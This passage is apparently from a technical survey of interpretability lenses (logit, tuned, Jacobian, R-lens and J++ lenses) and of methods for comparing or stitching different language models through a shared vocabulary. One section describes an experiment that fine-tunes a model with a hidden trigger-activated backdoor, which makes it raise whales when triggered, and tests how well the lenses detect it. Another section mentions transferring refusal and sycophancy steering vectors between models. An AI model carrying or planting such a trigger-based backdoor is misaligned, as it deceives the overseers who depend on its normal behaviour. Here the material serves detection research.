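"Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" examines this drift directly by comparing the covariance matrices of hidden states at different layers, which record how a hidden state's coordinates vary together. In Pythia 12B, these matrices became less alike the more layers separated them. Layer 4 also introduced two coordinates with such high variance that they dominated the covariance until they were removed. The covariance often changed sharply at the final layer, which is a problem for a method that reads every layer as if it were the final one.

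### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues corrected the logit lens in two steps. The logit lens treats the remaining layers as if they added nothing. If their updates do not average to zero, the output step expects a constant that an earlier hidden state does not yet contain, so the first correction is to add a learned vector b. The second is to multiply by a learned matrix A, which can undo a rotation like the one above. With a separate A and b for every layer, the tuned lens is

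tuned(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ)).

Training does not change the model. It starts from the logit lens, with A as the identity matrix, and adjusts A and b to minimise the average KL divergence between the model's final distribution and the lens's distribution. The target is the model's own output, so training needs no labelled data. Training for 250 steps, each on about 262,000 tokens, was enough. An earlier kind of probe learns a new unembedding matrix for each layer, with V times d entries, whereas A has only d times d. Learning the new unembedding took longer and often gave worse predictions.

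The tuned lens was much less biased than the logit lens and predicted text better on all the models tested. A lens trained for one layer also usually worked on neighbouring layers. The more the covariance matrices of two layers differed, the more a lens's performance dropped when it was moved between them (a rank correlation of −0.78 between similarity and the drop). This fits the idea that the coordinates change gradually from layer to layer. Fine-tuning changed them little. Belrose and colleagues trained a lens on LLaMA 13B and applied it to Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it. On one dataset it did at most 0.3 bits per byte worse than a lens trained on Vicuna itself, and on another they found no significant difference.

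But training a readout to match the final output can hide the model's intermediate steps. Take the prompt "the color of the planet fourth from the Sun is". A model that works this out in two steps first needs "Mars". If "Mars" reliably leads to "red" in the training text, the matrix that best predicts the output will send the direction for "Mars" to "red", and the readout will miss the intermediate step. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* makes this objection and, as Petrowitsch and colleagues summarise it, calls the tuned lens's objective correlational instead of causal.

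The same problem appears in a cruder form in early layers. In the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, Gurnee and colleagues found that the tuned lens's matrix was effectively the identity and that nearly all of its advantage over the logit lens came from the bias vector b. Because b is the same for every input, that part of the advantage didn't come from better use of the hidden state. A constant preference for common words would improve predictions in the same way.

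### The Jacobian lens, step by step

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues proposed to calculate the translation from the model's own later layers, without training a lens to predict anything.

The first step is a derivative. Choose a prompt, a layer ℓ and a position t. If we change one number in the hidden state h_ℓ,t very slightly, the change passes through the remaining layers and shifts the final-layer hidden state at the same position. Through attention, it also shifts the final-layer states at later positions. Suppose that raising the third number by 0.01 raises the fifth number of a final state by 0.02. The ratio, 2, goes into row 5, column 3 of a table with d rows and d columns. This table is the Jacobian,

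∂h_final,t' / ∂h_ℓ,t, for a final position t' at or after t.

Backpropagation, the procedure that also calculates gradients during training, gives the exact entries without any nudging.

The second step is to average. The paper's default corpus has 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens each, sampled from text resembling what models see in pretraining. Gurnee and colleagues average the Jacobians over prompts, source positions t and target positions t' to get one matrix for each layer:

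J_ℓ = average over prompts, t and t' ≥ t of ∂h_final,t' / ∂h_ℓ,t.

The third step puts this matrix where the logit lens had nothing:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)).

If J is the identity, the J-lens is the logit lens. In the four-item example, the only remaining layer multiplies the hidden state by A, so the derivative is A and the readout returns to "dog". If that layer also added a constant, the J-lens would omit it, because a constant does not change with the hidden state. The tuned lens would learn the constant as b.

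Fitting takes one forward pass and d backward passes per prompt. For the largest GPT-2, that would be 1,600 backward passes, though software can batch them. After fitting, each reading takes one extra matrix multiplication.

### Why average?

Researchers had already used Jacobians for single inputs. For example, *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025) uses them to decompose individual next-token predictions of Llama 3.2 3B. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the Jacobian for one prompt mixes the model's general disposition to express a concept in words with how that particular prompt uses the concept. The direction for "Mars" may make "red" more likely in a prompt about colours and "two" more likely in a prompt about moons. If it also tends to make "Mars" more likely wherever the planet might be named, averaging the Jacobian over many prompts keeps that effect and dilutes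 the other two.

A J-lens readout is therefore a list of words that a hidden state would make more likely across many contexts, now or later in the text. Barez and colleagues also contrast this with the older lenses, which mainly estimate the next token. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. The model only counted, but the middle-layer readouts included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. In the last few layers, the readouts changed to the next number in the count.

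A derivative describes the effect of small changes, but the lens multiplies J by the whole hidden state, which is not small. The Jacobian is also accurate only near the point where it was calculated, and the average of many Jacobians may not resemble any of them. So the definition alone doesn't guarantee that the readout means what it appears to mean, and the evidence has to come from tests.

### Sum or average, and other details of the recipe

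The paper's formula averages over later positions, but its pseudocode sums the effects on all later positions and then averages over source positions. The published reference code follows the pseudocode, according to Petrowitsch and colleagues. It also skips the first 16 positions of each prompt, where hidden states have unusual statistics because later positions attend to them heavily.

If all sequences have the same length and the average gives every pair of positions equal weight, the summed and averaged matrices differ only by a constant factor, which the normalisation before W_U removes. They differ by more than that only if the average is taken over later positions separately for each source position. The sum then gives more weight to early source positions, since more positions follow them.

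For Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues stop their default calculation at the second-to-last layer, because including the last one sometimes added noise to the readouts. They also tried fixing the attention weights, so that a change in a hidden state could alter what a head moves but not which positions it attends to. Other variants counted only effects on the same position or only effects on later ones. The results were fairly consistent. With as few as ten prompts, the J-lens beat the logit lens and the tuned lens at finding intermediate concepts, and more prompts improved it modestly.

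### The six-family recovery test

To test whether a lens shows intermediate steps, a researcher needs prompts where the step is known in advance but never stated in the text. Gurnee and colleagues used six families of such prompts. The examples below come from a later post, *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers*, which used similar prompts for five of the families.

| Family | Prompt | Concept to recover |
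|---|---|---|
| Multihop | "the color of the planet fourth from the Sun is" | Mars |
| Multilingual | Spanish for "the opposite of 'big' is" | small |
| Association | Strangers whisper and hold up phones when a woman buys groceries | fame |
| Typo | "We made a reservation at our favorite resturant" | restaurant |
| Poetry | First line of a couplet, ending in "fog" | dog |

The sixth family is order of operations, where the concept to recover is presumably a partial result, such as the 7 in (3 + 4) × 2.

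The score is based on pass@k, the share of prompts for which the right concept is among the top k items of the readout. Since no single k is obviously right, Gurnee and colleagues plot pass@k against the logarithm of k and take the area under the curve, scaled so that a lens that always ranks the concept first scores 1. Suppose the largest k is 1,000 and a lens ranks the concepts for four prompts at 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. These prompts contribute 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, which average to a score of 0.5. Moving a concept from rank 20 to rank 10 raises the score as much as moving it from rank 2 to rank 1.

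The J-lens scored highest on all six families. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for multihop and association and large for the other four. The tuned lens came last, and on association and poetry it recovered almost nothing. In these two families, the next token after the readout position is a full stop or a line break, so training a lens to predict the next token doesn't train it to show "fame" or "dog".

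The web tutorial *The Jacobian lens* gives an example from a much smaller model, with 0.8 billion parameters, using a French prompt that means "The season after summer is". In the middle layers, the fitted J-lens ranks "season" and "summer" about first and second, while the logit lens ranks them around 1,000th or worse.

The order reverses on next-token prediction. The tuned lens is best at every depth, as its training ensures, and the J-lens is worst, with a higher KL divergence from the final output than even the logit lens through most of the network. Gurnee and colleagues consider this a strength. That is reasonable for a method meant to show intermediate steps, but anyone who judges lenses by how early they recover the final answer will conclude that the J-lens doesn't work. This matters when interpreting negative results such as *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, a LessWrong post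 about a model on which the logit lens already does fairly well.

A high recovery score shows only that a concept can be decoded, so Gurnee and colleagues also changed hidden states along J-lens directions. This affected the output more than changing them along directions from the other lenses.

### Which layers need translating?

Gurnee and colleagues also compared the lenses with each other at each layer of Sonnet 4.5. Each lens assigns every vocabulary item a direction in the space of hidden states. For the J-lens, these directions are the rows of W_U J_ℓ. If two lenses give an item nearly the same direction, the translation between them changes little.

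In layers 0 to 33 of the paper's numbering, no two lenses gave the same top item, and probably none of the readouts meant much. J-lens directions were nearly perpendicular to those of the other two lenses. Between about layers 38 and 58, the J-lens began to show intermediate concepts that the logit lens mostly missed. The average cosine similarity between J-lens and logit lens directions rose from near zero to about 0.7 over these layers, but their top items still rarely matched. From about layer 62, the logit lens also began to show useful concepts, and its readouts increasingly resembled those of the J-lens. In the last few layers, all three lenses gave the model's next token.

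Translation makes the most difference in layers from just before the middle of the network to somewhat past it. In later layers, the logit lens can substitute for it and takes little compute. In earlier layers, a standard J-lens does not help much, and its developers call the readouts from roughly the first third of the model noisy and largely uninterpretable.

### Is the average a best linear fit?

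Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, asked what the averaged Jacobian approximates. Let y be the average of the final-layer hidden states at the current position and all later ones. Suppose we wanted to predict y from the hidden state h with a matrix W and a constant, making the squared error as small as possible over a large text. Ordinary least-squares regression gives the answer:

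W* = Cov(y, h) Cov(h)⁻¹.

This matrix depends on how y and h vary together in the data and involves no derivatives. But if y is a smooth function of h, and h follows a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in d dimensions), the average Jacobian equals W* exactly. This follows from Stein's lemma. Integration by parts turns the average slope of a function into an average of its values, weighted by how steeply the probability density rises or falls at each point. For a Gaussian, this steepness is proportional to the distance from the mean, and least squares uses the same weighting.

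If hidden states were Gaussian, the J-lens would therefore give the best linear prediction of the present and future final-layer states from a hidden state. The remaining error would come from curvature, which no matrix can reproduce. In Qwen3-8B, Yan and colleagues found that both this error and the error from non-Gaussian states shrink in layers closer to the output. They think this explains why J-lens readouts fail in early layers.

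In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) object that transformer hidden states are notoriously non-Gaussian, with a few activations orders of magnitude larger than the rest. A one-variable example shows how much this can matter. Let y = h³, where h has mean 0 and variance 1. The average slope is the average of 3h², which is 3. If h is Gaussian, the least-squares slope is also 3. But if h is 0 in 99% of cases and +10 or −10 equally often in the rest, the variance is still 1 and the average slope is still 3, but the least-squares slope is 100. Rare, huge values affect a regression much more than they affect an average of slopes.

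Yan and colleagues account for the difference with a separate error term, which they measure. Final-layer states also depend on the hidden states at other positions, as well as on h. Because those other hidden states are correlated with h, a regression would attribute part of their influence to h, which the Jacobian does not. Gurnee and colleagues mention both problems when they use Stein's lemma to motivate a related lens. The least-squares view is probably best treated as a rough guide to late layers.

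### Short horizons

In the second half of the same paper, Yan and colleagues examine which positions contribute most to the average. For each pair of positions, they calculate the squared size of the Jacobian, which they call energy. A small fraction of pairs accounted for most of the energy. Many were on or near the diagonal, where the source and target are the same or neighbouring positions. Others involved a single position that affected many later ones or was affected by many earlier ones. So although the formula averages over the rest of the text, the matrix mostly reflects nearby effects and a few unusual positions.

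If the other pairs are mostly noise, leaving them out should help. The researchers fitted J-lenses to Qwen3-8B on 200 text samples and tested them on the six families. They counted the layer-and-position cells whose top ten included the intermediate concept, and the number of consecutive layers, counting back from the last, where the correct next token ranked first.

| Pairs kept in the average | Cells with the concept | Final layers with the next token |
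|---|---|---|
| All | 18.7 | 0.94 |
| 20% with the highest energy | 22.1 | 1.00 |
| 10% with the highest energy | 22.0 | 1.00 |
| 1% with the highest energy | 16.5 | 0.98 |
| Diagonal only | 17.1 | 1.00 |
| All except the diagonal | 15.0 | 0.63 |

Keeping the top 10% or 20% helped on average, though on multihop prompts it gave slightly fewer cells than the ordinary J-lens. The last two rows show that removing the diagonal hurt both next-token predictions and concepts, although the researchers had expected the diagonal to carry the predictions and the rest to carry the concepts. The diagonal alone kept over 90% of the ordinary lens's score for concepts. At least in this model, much of what the J-lens finds does not depend on effects at distant later positions, even though words the model might say later are central to the method's motivation. The researchers describe the work as still in progress.

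### Which directions survive the averaging?

Ostrow and colleagues take a different approach, which needs no assumption about the distribution of hidden states. They ask which directions J amplifies most. Take a direction v of length 1 and look at how the final-layer states respond to a small change along v, in many contexts and at many later positions. The responses are vectors, so they can cancel when averaged. The length of Jv is the product of three numbers:

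length of Jv = a × ρ_τ × ρ_c.

The magnitude a is the average length of the individual responses. The lag coherence ρ_τ is the fraction of this length that remains after averaging over later positions within each context. The context coherence ρ_c is the fraction of that remaining length left after also averaging over contexts. Both fractions lie between 0 and 1. Three invented directions show how they work.

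| Response to a change along v | a | ρ_τ | ρ_c | Length of Jv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| (1, 0) in half the contexts, (−0.6, 0.8) in the other half | 1 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Alternates between (1, 0) and (−1, 0) from one position to the next | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The direction with the weakest individual responses comes out strongest because its effect is always the same. Under this theory, the J-lens should therefore favour information like the topic of a document over information that changes with every word, such as part of speech. When someone asked Claude to concentrate on one thing while solving something else, the thing it was asked to concentrate on showed up in the readouts. Ostrow and colleagues use the theory to explain this result, since that thing would have been present at every position.

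The formula is true of any set of matrices, since each denominator cancels the previous numerator, so experiments are needed to test whether it predicts anything about trained models. Ostrow and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on artificial sequences generated by three hidden variables. In one set of runs, the variables differed in how long they kept their values, which affects a; in another, in how fast they cycled through their values (ρ_τ); and in a third, in how often a preceding key reversed the meaning of what the model saw (ρ_c). The strongest J-lens directions matched the hidden variables in the predicted order, with one exception among the runs on ρ_τ. The results for ρ_c were noisier, and several directions corresponded to other patterns, such as whether the current token revealed the hidden variables at all.

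These are toy models, and the theory is about the directions J amplifies most, not about individual words. An item's J-lens vector is a mixture of such directions, weighted by how strongly J amplifies each one and how closely its effect aligns with the item's row in W_U. Still, the formula shows that a hidden state could have a large effect on the answer and hardly appear in the readout, if the effect depends on the context. Ostrow and colleagues give the example of a prompt announcing that today is opposite day, so that the model has to process everything else differently.

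The paper also suggests a family of lenses, called ω-J-lenses, to recover some of what the average loses. Before averaging, these lenses multiply the Jacobian for a position τ tokens later by e^(−iωτ), a complex number that rotates as τ increases. When ω = 0, this factor is always 1 and the result is the ordinary average. Other values of ω favour effects that oscillate at a matching rate. In the toy models, these lenses picked out the faster-changing variables, as predicted. A similar lens might pick out syntax in a language model, but the paper doesn't test this.

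### Cleaner derivatives for early layers

Early J-lens readouts are often full of fragments and symbols unrelated to the text. Either early layers contain nothing that can be read as words, or they do and the J-lens fails to read it. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* argues for the second explanation. The J-lens calculates derivatives backwards through every layer above the one it reads, so errors may accumulate, especially for early layers, which are furthest from the output.

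The R-lens averages a modified derivative instead, using three rules from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method for tracing a network's output back to its inputs. The first rule concerns normalisation. The states (0.9, 0.5) and (1.8, 1.0) are identical after normalisation, so the derivative of the normalised vector along the hidden state is zero, as if the state had no influence on it. The R-lens treats the size by which the model divides as a constant, so this derivative is no longer zero. The second rule concerns the nonlinear functions in the feed-forward part, which multiply a number by a factor that depends on that number. The R-lens holds the factor constant, which makes the function linear. The third rule applies where a model multiplies two quantities, p and q. Ordinary derivatives would credit each with pq, which adds up to twice the actual product, so the R-lens credits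 each with half of pq. The rules don't change the model's forward calculation or the derivatives through attention.

The test compared the R-lens and the J-lens by pass@10, averaged over layers, on prompts like those in the table of families above. The R-lens did no better than the J-lens on the smallest models, but it did better on the others, and its advantage grew with size, up to DeepSeek-V4-Flash with 284 billion parameters. In "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", the R-lens showed "Japan" at the token "sushi" in layer 2, compared with layer 14 for the J-lens. On the misspelling "aganst", the R-lens ranked "against" first at layer 4, while the J-lens never showed it at that position.

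The post's examples support its conclusion that early layers contain content that can be read as words, but they are weaker evidence about when the model begins to reason. "Japan" at layer 2 may be something the model associates with "sushi" in any text, before it starts on the question about a capital. The modified derivative also no longer gives the true effect of a small change, so there is less reason to consider the R-lens causal by construction than the J-lens. The post therefore includes a removal test on 30 multihop questions. On nearly all models, removing the R-lens direction for the intermediate concept reduced accuracy much more than removing the J-lens or logit-lens direction. The Hugging Face collection *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* provides matched J-lenses and R-lenses for eight models, so others can repeat the comparison.

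The J++-lens, by Kola Ayonrinde and Jack Lindsey, combines a relevance-propagation backward pass with a selective average. Petrowitsch and colleagues describe the procedure. It sorts the hidden states of each layer into eight clusters of similar vectors and averages the Jacobian separately for each cluster. The final matrix is a weighted sum of the eight averages,

J⁺⁺ = w_1 J_1 + w_2 J_2 + … + w_8 J_8.

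The developers choose the weights using tasks with a known intermediate step. A prompt might ask how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has, and the lens should show "heart". Clusters that give incoherent readouts get a small or negative weight. The result is again one matrix per layer, so readings take no more compute than with the J-lens. But unlike the J-lens, the J++-lens needs labelled examples, and a high score on a recovery test with similar tasks would partly reflect that fitting.

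Petrowitsch and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B to behave normally until a secret trigger appeared in the prompt, and then to do something odd, such as bringing up whales. They subtracted the original weights from the new ones, extracted the strongest directions from the difference and read them through each lens. With all layers combined, the best-ranked whale word came 28th with the logit lens, 43rd with the J-lens and first with the J++-lens. The J-lens did better than the logit lens in the typical layer, with a median rank of 7 compared with 48, but it also raised the same unrelated words in many layers, and these outranked the whale words in the combined list.

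The J++-lens beat the logit lens in all 12 versions of the experiment and put a relevant word in the top ten in 11. All 12 versions used the same base model, with one training run each. When the researchers compared hidden states instead of weights, neither the J-lens nor the J++-lens consistently beat the logit lens.

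## Can different models be compared through a shared vocabulary?

Subtracting a base model's weights from those of its fine-tuned version makes sense because the two models use nearly the same coordinates. Two models trained separately have unrelated coordinates, so researchers need some other common reference to compare them.

Dar and colleagues proposed comparing models through the vocabulary. Their strongest claim is that all transformers with the same tokeniser already work implicitly in one vocabulary space. The vocabulary gives the models a common reference and gives each coordinate a name that people can read. Several later methods need it for only one of these purposes.

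### Matching the layers of two BERTs

The first test used MultiBERTs, a set of 25 BERT-base models that differ only in their random seeds. Dar and colleagues took one kind of weight, such as feed-forward values, from two of these models, A and B, and projected every vector into vocabulary space with its own model's embeddings. They computed the Pearson correlation between each projected vector from A and each from B, then averaged the absolute correlations for every pair of layers. They used absolute values because two models might encode the same information in opposite directions. The Hungarian algorithm then paired each layer of A with exactly one layer of B to maximize the sum of the average correlations between paired layers.

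For every kind of weight, layers tended to pair with the same-numbered layer in the other model. Without the projection, the pairing looked random. This result is better than the theory gave reason to expect, since the derivation doesn't cover BERT, which has a nonlinear output step.

But the comparison without projection was bound to fail, because it matched up unrelated coordinates. A little algebra shows what the projection adds. Leaving aside the centring in a Pearson correlation, the similarity of a vector x from A and a vector y from B is

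(E_Aᵀx) · (E_Bᵀy) = xᵀ(E_A E_Bᵀ)y.

The comparison uses the vocabulary's tens of thousands of coordinates only through E_A E_Bᵀ, a small matrix that translates between the two models' coordinates. The experiment shows that this translation is good enough to tell layers apart, but not that single vectors in the two models have the same meaning. Averages over thousands of vectors could also match for a cruder reason, such as how strongly each layer favours common words.

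### Stitching two models without training

A harder test, called stitching, is to run one model's later layers on another model's hidden states. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) describes earlier work that trained a linear layer to connect the two networks. Dar and colleagues instead calculated the connection from the embeddings alone.

Take a hidden state h_A from model A. We want a hidden state h_B for model B that gives every vocabulary item the same score:

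E_Bᵀh_B = E_Aᵀh_A.

This is one equation per vocabulary item, with only as many unknowns as B has dimensions, so there is usually no exact solution. The choice of h_B with the smallest squared error is

h_B = (E_B E_Bᵀ)⁻¹ E_B E_Aᵀ h_A = (E_A E_B⁺)ᵀ h_A,

where E_B⁺ is the pseudo-inverse. With hidden states as rows, as in the 2022 paper, the map is simply E_A E_B⁺. The paper uses the pseudo-inverse here, and not the transpose, because nobody has to read the scores along the way.

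If B's embeddings are a rotation of A's, so that E_B = QE_A and QᵀQ = I, the formula simplifies to h_B = Qh_A. It recovers the rotation exactly, without Q being known in advance. In the four-item vocabulary, if B's embeddings are A's turned by 90 degrees, the hidden state (0.9, 0.5) becomes (−0.5, 0.9) and all four scores stay the same. If B instead has A's embeddings except that "run" lies at (0, −1), opposite "Paris" rather than "cat", the best available state is about (0.85, 0.68).

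| Vocabulary item | Score in A | Score in B, embeddings rotated | Score in B, "run" moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| dog | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.09 |
| Paris | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| run | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.68 |

Moving one word has changed every score. With real vocabularies, the map is a compromise among tens of thousands of such disagreements.

Matching scores may not be enough either. If B's embeddings are twice as long as A's, the map halves the hidden state, which keeps all the scores equal. But with tied weights, B's input vector for "cat" is twice as long as A's, whereas the map would make it half as long. In general, if E_B = ME_A for an invertible matrix M, the map is the inverse transpose of M. This equals M, and so fits both the input and output of a tied model, only if M is a rotation.

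Dar and colleagues took hidden states from the 24-layer GPT-2 medium, applied the map and passed the results to the top three layers of the 12-layer GPT-2, which they had fine-tuned to classify IMDB film reviews. (Elsewhere, the paper describes the fine-tuned model as the source of the hidden states, not the receiver.) They tried hidden states from different layers of GPT-2 medium. Three of the 11 random seeds gave classifiers that did significantly better than the 50% accuracy expected by chance, reaching about 70% with hidden states from the top layers.

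In those three runs, some information about sentiment passed between the models through an untrained connection, but most runs failed. The map reduces 1,024 dimensions to 768, so it discards at least 256. It also relies on logit-lens scores in both models, which are least reliable in layers far from the output. Fine-tuning changed only the top three layers, so the embeddings and the map were presumably the same in every run. If so, whether a stitched model worked depended partly on which solution the fine-tuned layers happened to reach.

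### Carrying directions instead of whole states

Later researchers had more success with the smaller task of moving steering vectors between models. A steering vector makes some behaviour more likely when added to a model's hidden states. To work in another model, it only has to point in roughly the right direction.

*Word Embeddings Are Steers for Language Models* (2023) instead steers with a matrix W, adding a small multiple of cᵀWe_v to the score of vocabulary item v, where c is the model's context vector and e_v is the item's embedding. If H is a linear map from the target model's word embeddings to the source's, then HᵀWH takes the place of W in the target. The paper applied a matrix learned on GPT-2 large to models ranging from the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to GPT-J-6B. This substitution applies H to context vectors as well as word embeddings, and the two models' ordinary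 scores then agree only if HᵀH = I, so this method also works best if the embeddings differ by a rotation.

*Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (Lee, Weber and colleagues, 2025) compares embeddings across models of different sizes. For 20,000 vocabulary items, the researchers computed the cosine similarity of every pair in each model, then correlated these similarities between models. The correlations were high for most models within the GPT-2 and Llama 3 families, but not for the Gemma 2 models. In the larger Llama 3 models, which have separate input and output vectors, they were high only for the output vectors. The local arrangement of the vectors was also similar. When the researchers rebuilt each item's vector as a weighted sum of its ten nearest neighbours, most items needed similar weights in different models.

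Emb2Emb uses least squares to fit a matrix that maps the output vectors of 100,000 tokens in one model to those of the same tokens in another. A steering vector from the first model is multiplied by this matrix and added to the second model's hidden states. Vectors from the 1B and 3B versions of Llama 3 were used to steer the 8B version on seven behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal. In most cases, they changed the 8B model's choices on two-option questions in much the same way as its own vectors did. Toxicity vectors also usually transferred between sizes of GPT-2. *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model* (2025) later used Emb2Emb to transfer a probe from a model trained on one task to a general reasoning model.

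Emb2Emb fits word vectors to word vectors, whereas the similar stitching map from 2022 fits scores to scores. If E_B = ME_A, Emb2Emb recovers M and stitching gives the inverse transpose of M, which equals M only for a rotation. Emb2Emb has the better record, but that doesn't prove it is the better map, because its task was easier. It transferred steering vectors, whose strength a researcher can adjust until they work, whereas the stitched layers needed a complete hidden state.

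### When the tokenisers differ

These methods match vocabulary items one by one, so they need items that both models have. If one model's tokeniser splits "Colosseum" into four tokens and another's stores it as one, that single token has no match in the first model's vocabulary. The two vocabularies may also differ in size, and item number 5,000 in one does not correspond to item number 5,000 in the other.

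The simplest remedy is to use only the words that the vocabularies share. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) compares five families of models with different tokenisers (Pythia, Qwen3, OLMo-2, Llama-3 and Gemma-3). Of the 40,000 most frequent English words, 13,369 were single tokens in all five and passed filters that, for example, removed function words and words of three letters or fewer. This is plenty for fitting a map between hidden states, but the shared vocabulary excludes punctuation, word fragments, code and other languages.

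A second remedy replaces vocabulary items with examples. *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication* (2022) describes each vector by its cosine similarities to a set of anchors, which are the vectors that the same model gives to chosen inputs. If a second model processes the same inputs, the two models' lists of similarities can be compared number by number. Rotating or uniformly rescaling a model's vectors doesn't change the lists, because cosines stay the same. Vocabulary scores are similar, but they use the vocabulary's vectors as anchors and dot products instead of cosines.

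With relative representations, someone can train a classifier on one encoder's lists of similarities to anchor examples, then attach it to another encoder with no further training. The receiving part must be trained on such lists, which was not necessary in the 2022 stitching experiment. The method also assumes that the spaces are nearly the same up to rotation and scale, which *Relative Representations* (2024) presents as an empirical finding. The choice of anchors matters too, so *Improving Relative Representations with Learned Anchors and Whitened Inner Products* (2026) learns weighted mixtures of examples to use as anchors. It replaces the cosine with another measure of similarity.

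*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces vec2vec, a method for translating between text-embedding models without any matched items or examples. These models turn a whole passage into one vector for purposes such as search. The researchers trained vec2vec on one model's vectors for a million passages and another model's vectors for a million other passages. Small networks map each model's vectors into and out of a shared space. Training pushes translated vectors to be indistinguishable from the target model's own, to keep their similarities to one another, and to return to where they started when translated back.

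Jha and colleagues tested each translation by checking whether the true vector, among 8,192 candidates, was the nearest to the translated one. For passages like those in training, it was the nearest in 82% to 100% of cases, depending on the pair of models. But between the three models built on BERT (GTE, Stella and E5), matching the untranslated vectors already found the right candidate at least 99% of the time. Translation helped more between models with different foundations, such as Granite and GTR, where untranslated vectors did no better than chance and translated ones reached 99%.

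Medical records were harder to match. In translation from GTR to E5, the correct record was nearest in only 1% of cases and had an average rank of 1,414, even though the cosine similarity between translated and true vectors was 0.82. If all the vectors in a collection resemble one another, cosine similarity can be high even between vectors for different records. Training was also unstable, so the researchers kept the best of several attempts. *mini-vec2vec* (2025) aligns the embedding spaces of different models with linear transformations.

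| Method | Common reference | Does it use a vocabulary? |
|---|---|---|
| Stitching map of Dar and colleagues | All items of one tokeniser | Yes |
| Emb2Emb of Lee and colleagues | 100,000 items of one tokeniser | Yes |
| Word maps of Murphy and Brostow | Words that are single items in every tokeniser | Yes, in part |
| Relative representations | Example inputs that both models process | No |
| vec2vec of Jha and colleagues | The overall shape of two collections of vectors | No |

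The last two methods require the models to have less in common, but they no longer identify what a vector means. For example, vec2vec can show that two vectors mean the same thing, but not what that meaning is, because the coordinates in its shared space have no labels.

### Do separately trained models share a geometry?

All these methods depend on models arranging words or texts in similar ways. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that neural networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they grow, even if some learn from images and others from text. Researchers often measure similarity between models with centred kernel alignment (CKA). This method gives both models the same inputs, makes a table of how similar the inputs are to one another in each model, and compares the two tables. A score of 1 means the tables are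 proportional.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that such scores can rise with model size even when the models' representations are no more similar. On the usual version of CKA, two unrelated models have an expected score above 0. That score grows roughly with d/n, the number of dimensions divided by the number of inputs, so wider models look more alike. Many studies also report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs to choose from. To correct for both problems, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the inputs of one model many times, recalculated the score each time, and counted only similarity above the level that shuffling produced.

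After this correction, most of the apparent convergence between vision and language models on global measures disappeared. The nearest neighbours of each input still overlapped between models, but the distances to those neighbours did not match. The overlap expected by chance is k/(n − 1) for k neighbours among n inputs, whatever the model's width, which gives 1% for 10 neighbours among 1,001 inputs.

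*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) gives another reason for caution, reporting that randomly initialised language models had a CKA of 0.864, against 0.612 for trained ones. It concludes that the similarity left after training comes from shared architecture and data, not from a common model of reality. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) separates agreement about relations from agreement about distances, and its subtitle, "Structure over Geometry", favours relations. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) argues that the rival accounts can differ because they use different criteria. Critics had cited the collapse of neighbour overlap on larger sets of inputs as evidence against fine-grained convergence. The paper attributes this collapse at least partly to using a fixed number of neighbours, which covers shorter distances when there are more inputs.

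Comparing models through a shared vocabulary depends mainly on whether a simple map fitted on some words works for others. Agreement about neighbours alone wouldn't guarantee this, since a rotation has to preserve every distance. Whether similarity grows with model size, and what causes it, doesn't matter much for this purpose.

Murphy and Brostow tested this directly on the J-lens directions of 23 language models. They used a version of CKA that gives unrelated models an average score of 0 and compared models at the same relative depth instead of searching for the best pair of layers. These choices avoid both of the problems above. Across 207 pairs of models from different families, CKA rose from 0.50 in the first layer to 0.78 in late layers. The unembedding vectors alone scored 0.64. When the researchers gave the layers random weights but kept the trained unembedding matrix, the score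 was still 0.57. Much of the agreement therefore comes from the output vectors and not from what the layers do with them.

The researchers then fitted a rotation between pairs of models on 6,000 words and used it to transfer the J-lens directions of 300 other words from one model to the other. They tested whether a transferred direction had the same side effects, across 2,499 other words, as the receiving model's own direction. For example, adding a direction for "dog" should also make "puppy" more likely than "carburetor". The rank correlation between the side effects was 0.78 in the middle layers and 0.72 in late layers. The best unrestricted linear map did only slightly better, at 0.85 and 0.78. Most of this gap closed when the researchers also adjusted for how much each model stretches its own axes.

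A rotation fits exactly, up to overall scale, if the dot products between words are proportional in the two models. The 2022 stitching map is exact under the same condition, which real models meet only approximately. Murphy and Brostow explain that angles are worth comparing because layers normalise the hidden state before using it. Someone could therefore rotate a model's coordinates and adjust the weights to compensate, but couldn't do the same after stretching some coordinates more than others. This fixes the angles within each model but doesn't explain why two models should have similar angles, which Murphy and Brostow leave as a conjecture based on the Platonic hypothesis.

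The results also suggest why the 2022 map worked poorly away from the output. At 20% to 33% of a model's depth, a linear map between plain unembeddings reached a correlation of only 0.44 to 0.48, compared with about 0.85 for J-lens directions. But maps fitted on hidden states worked about as well between language models, so the J-lens is not essential.

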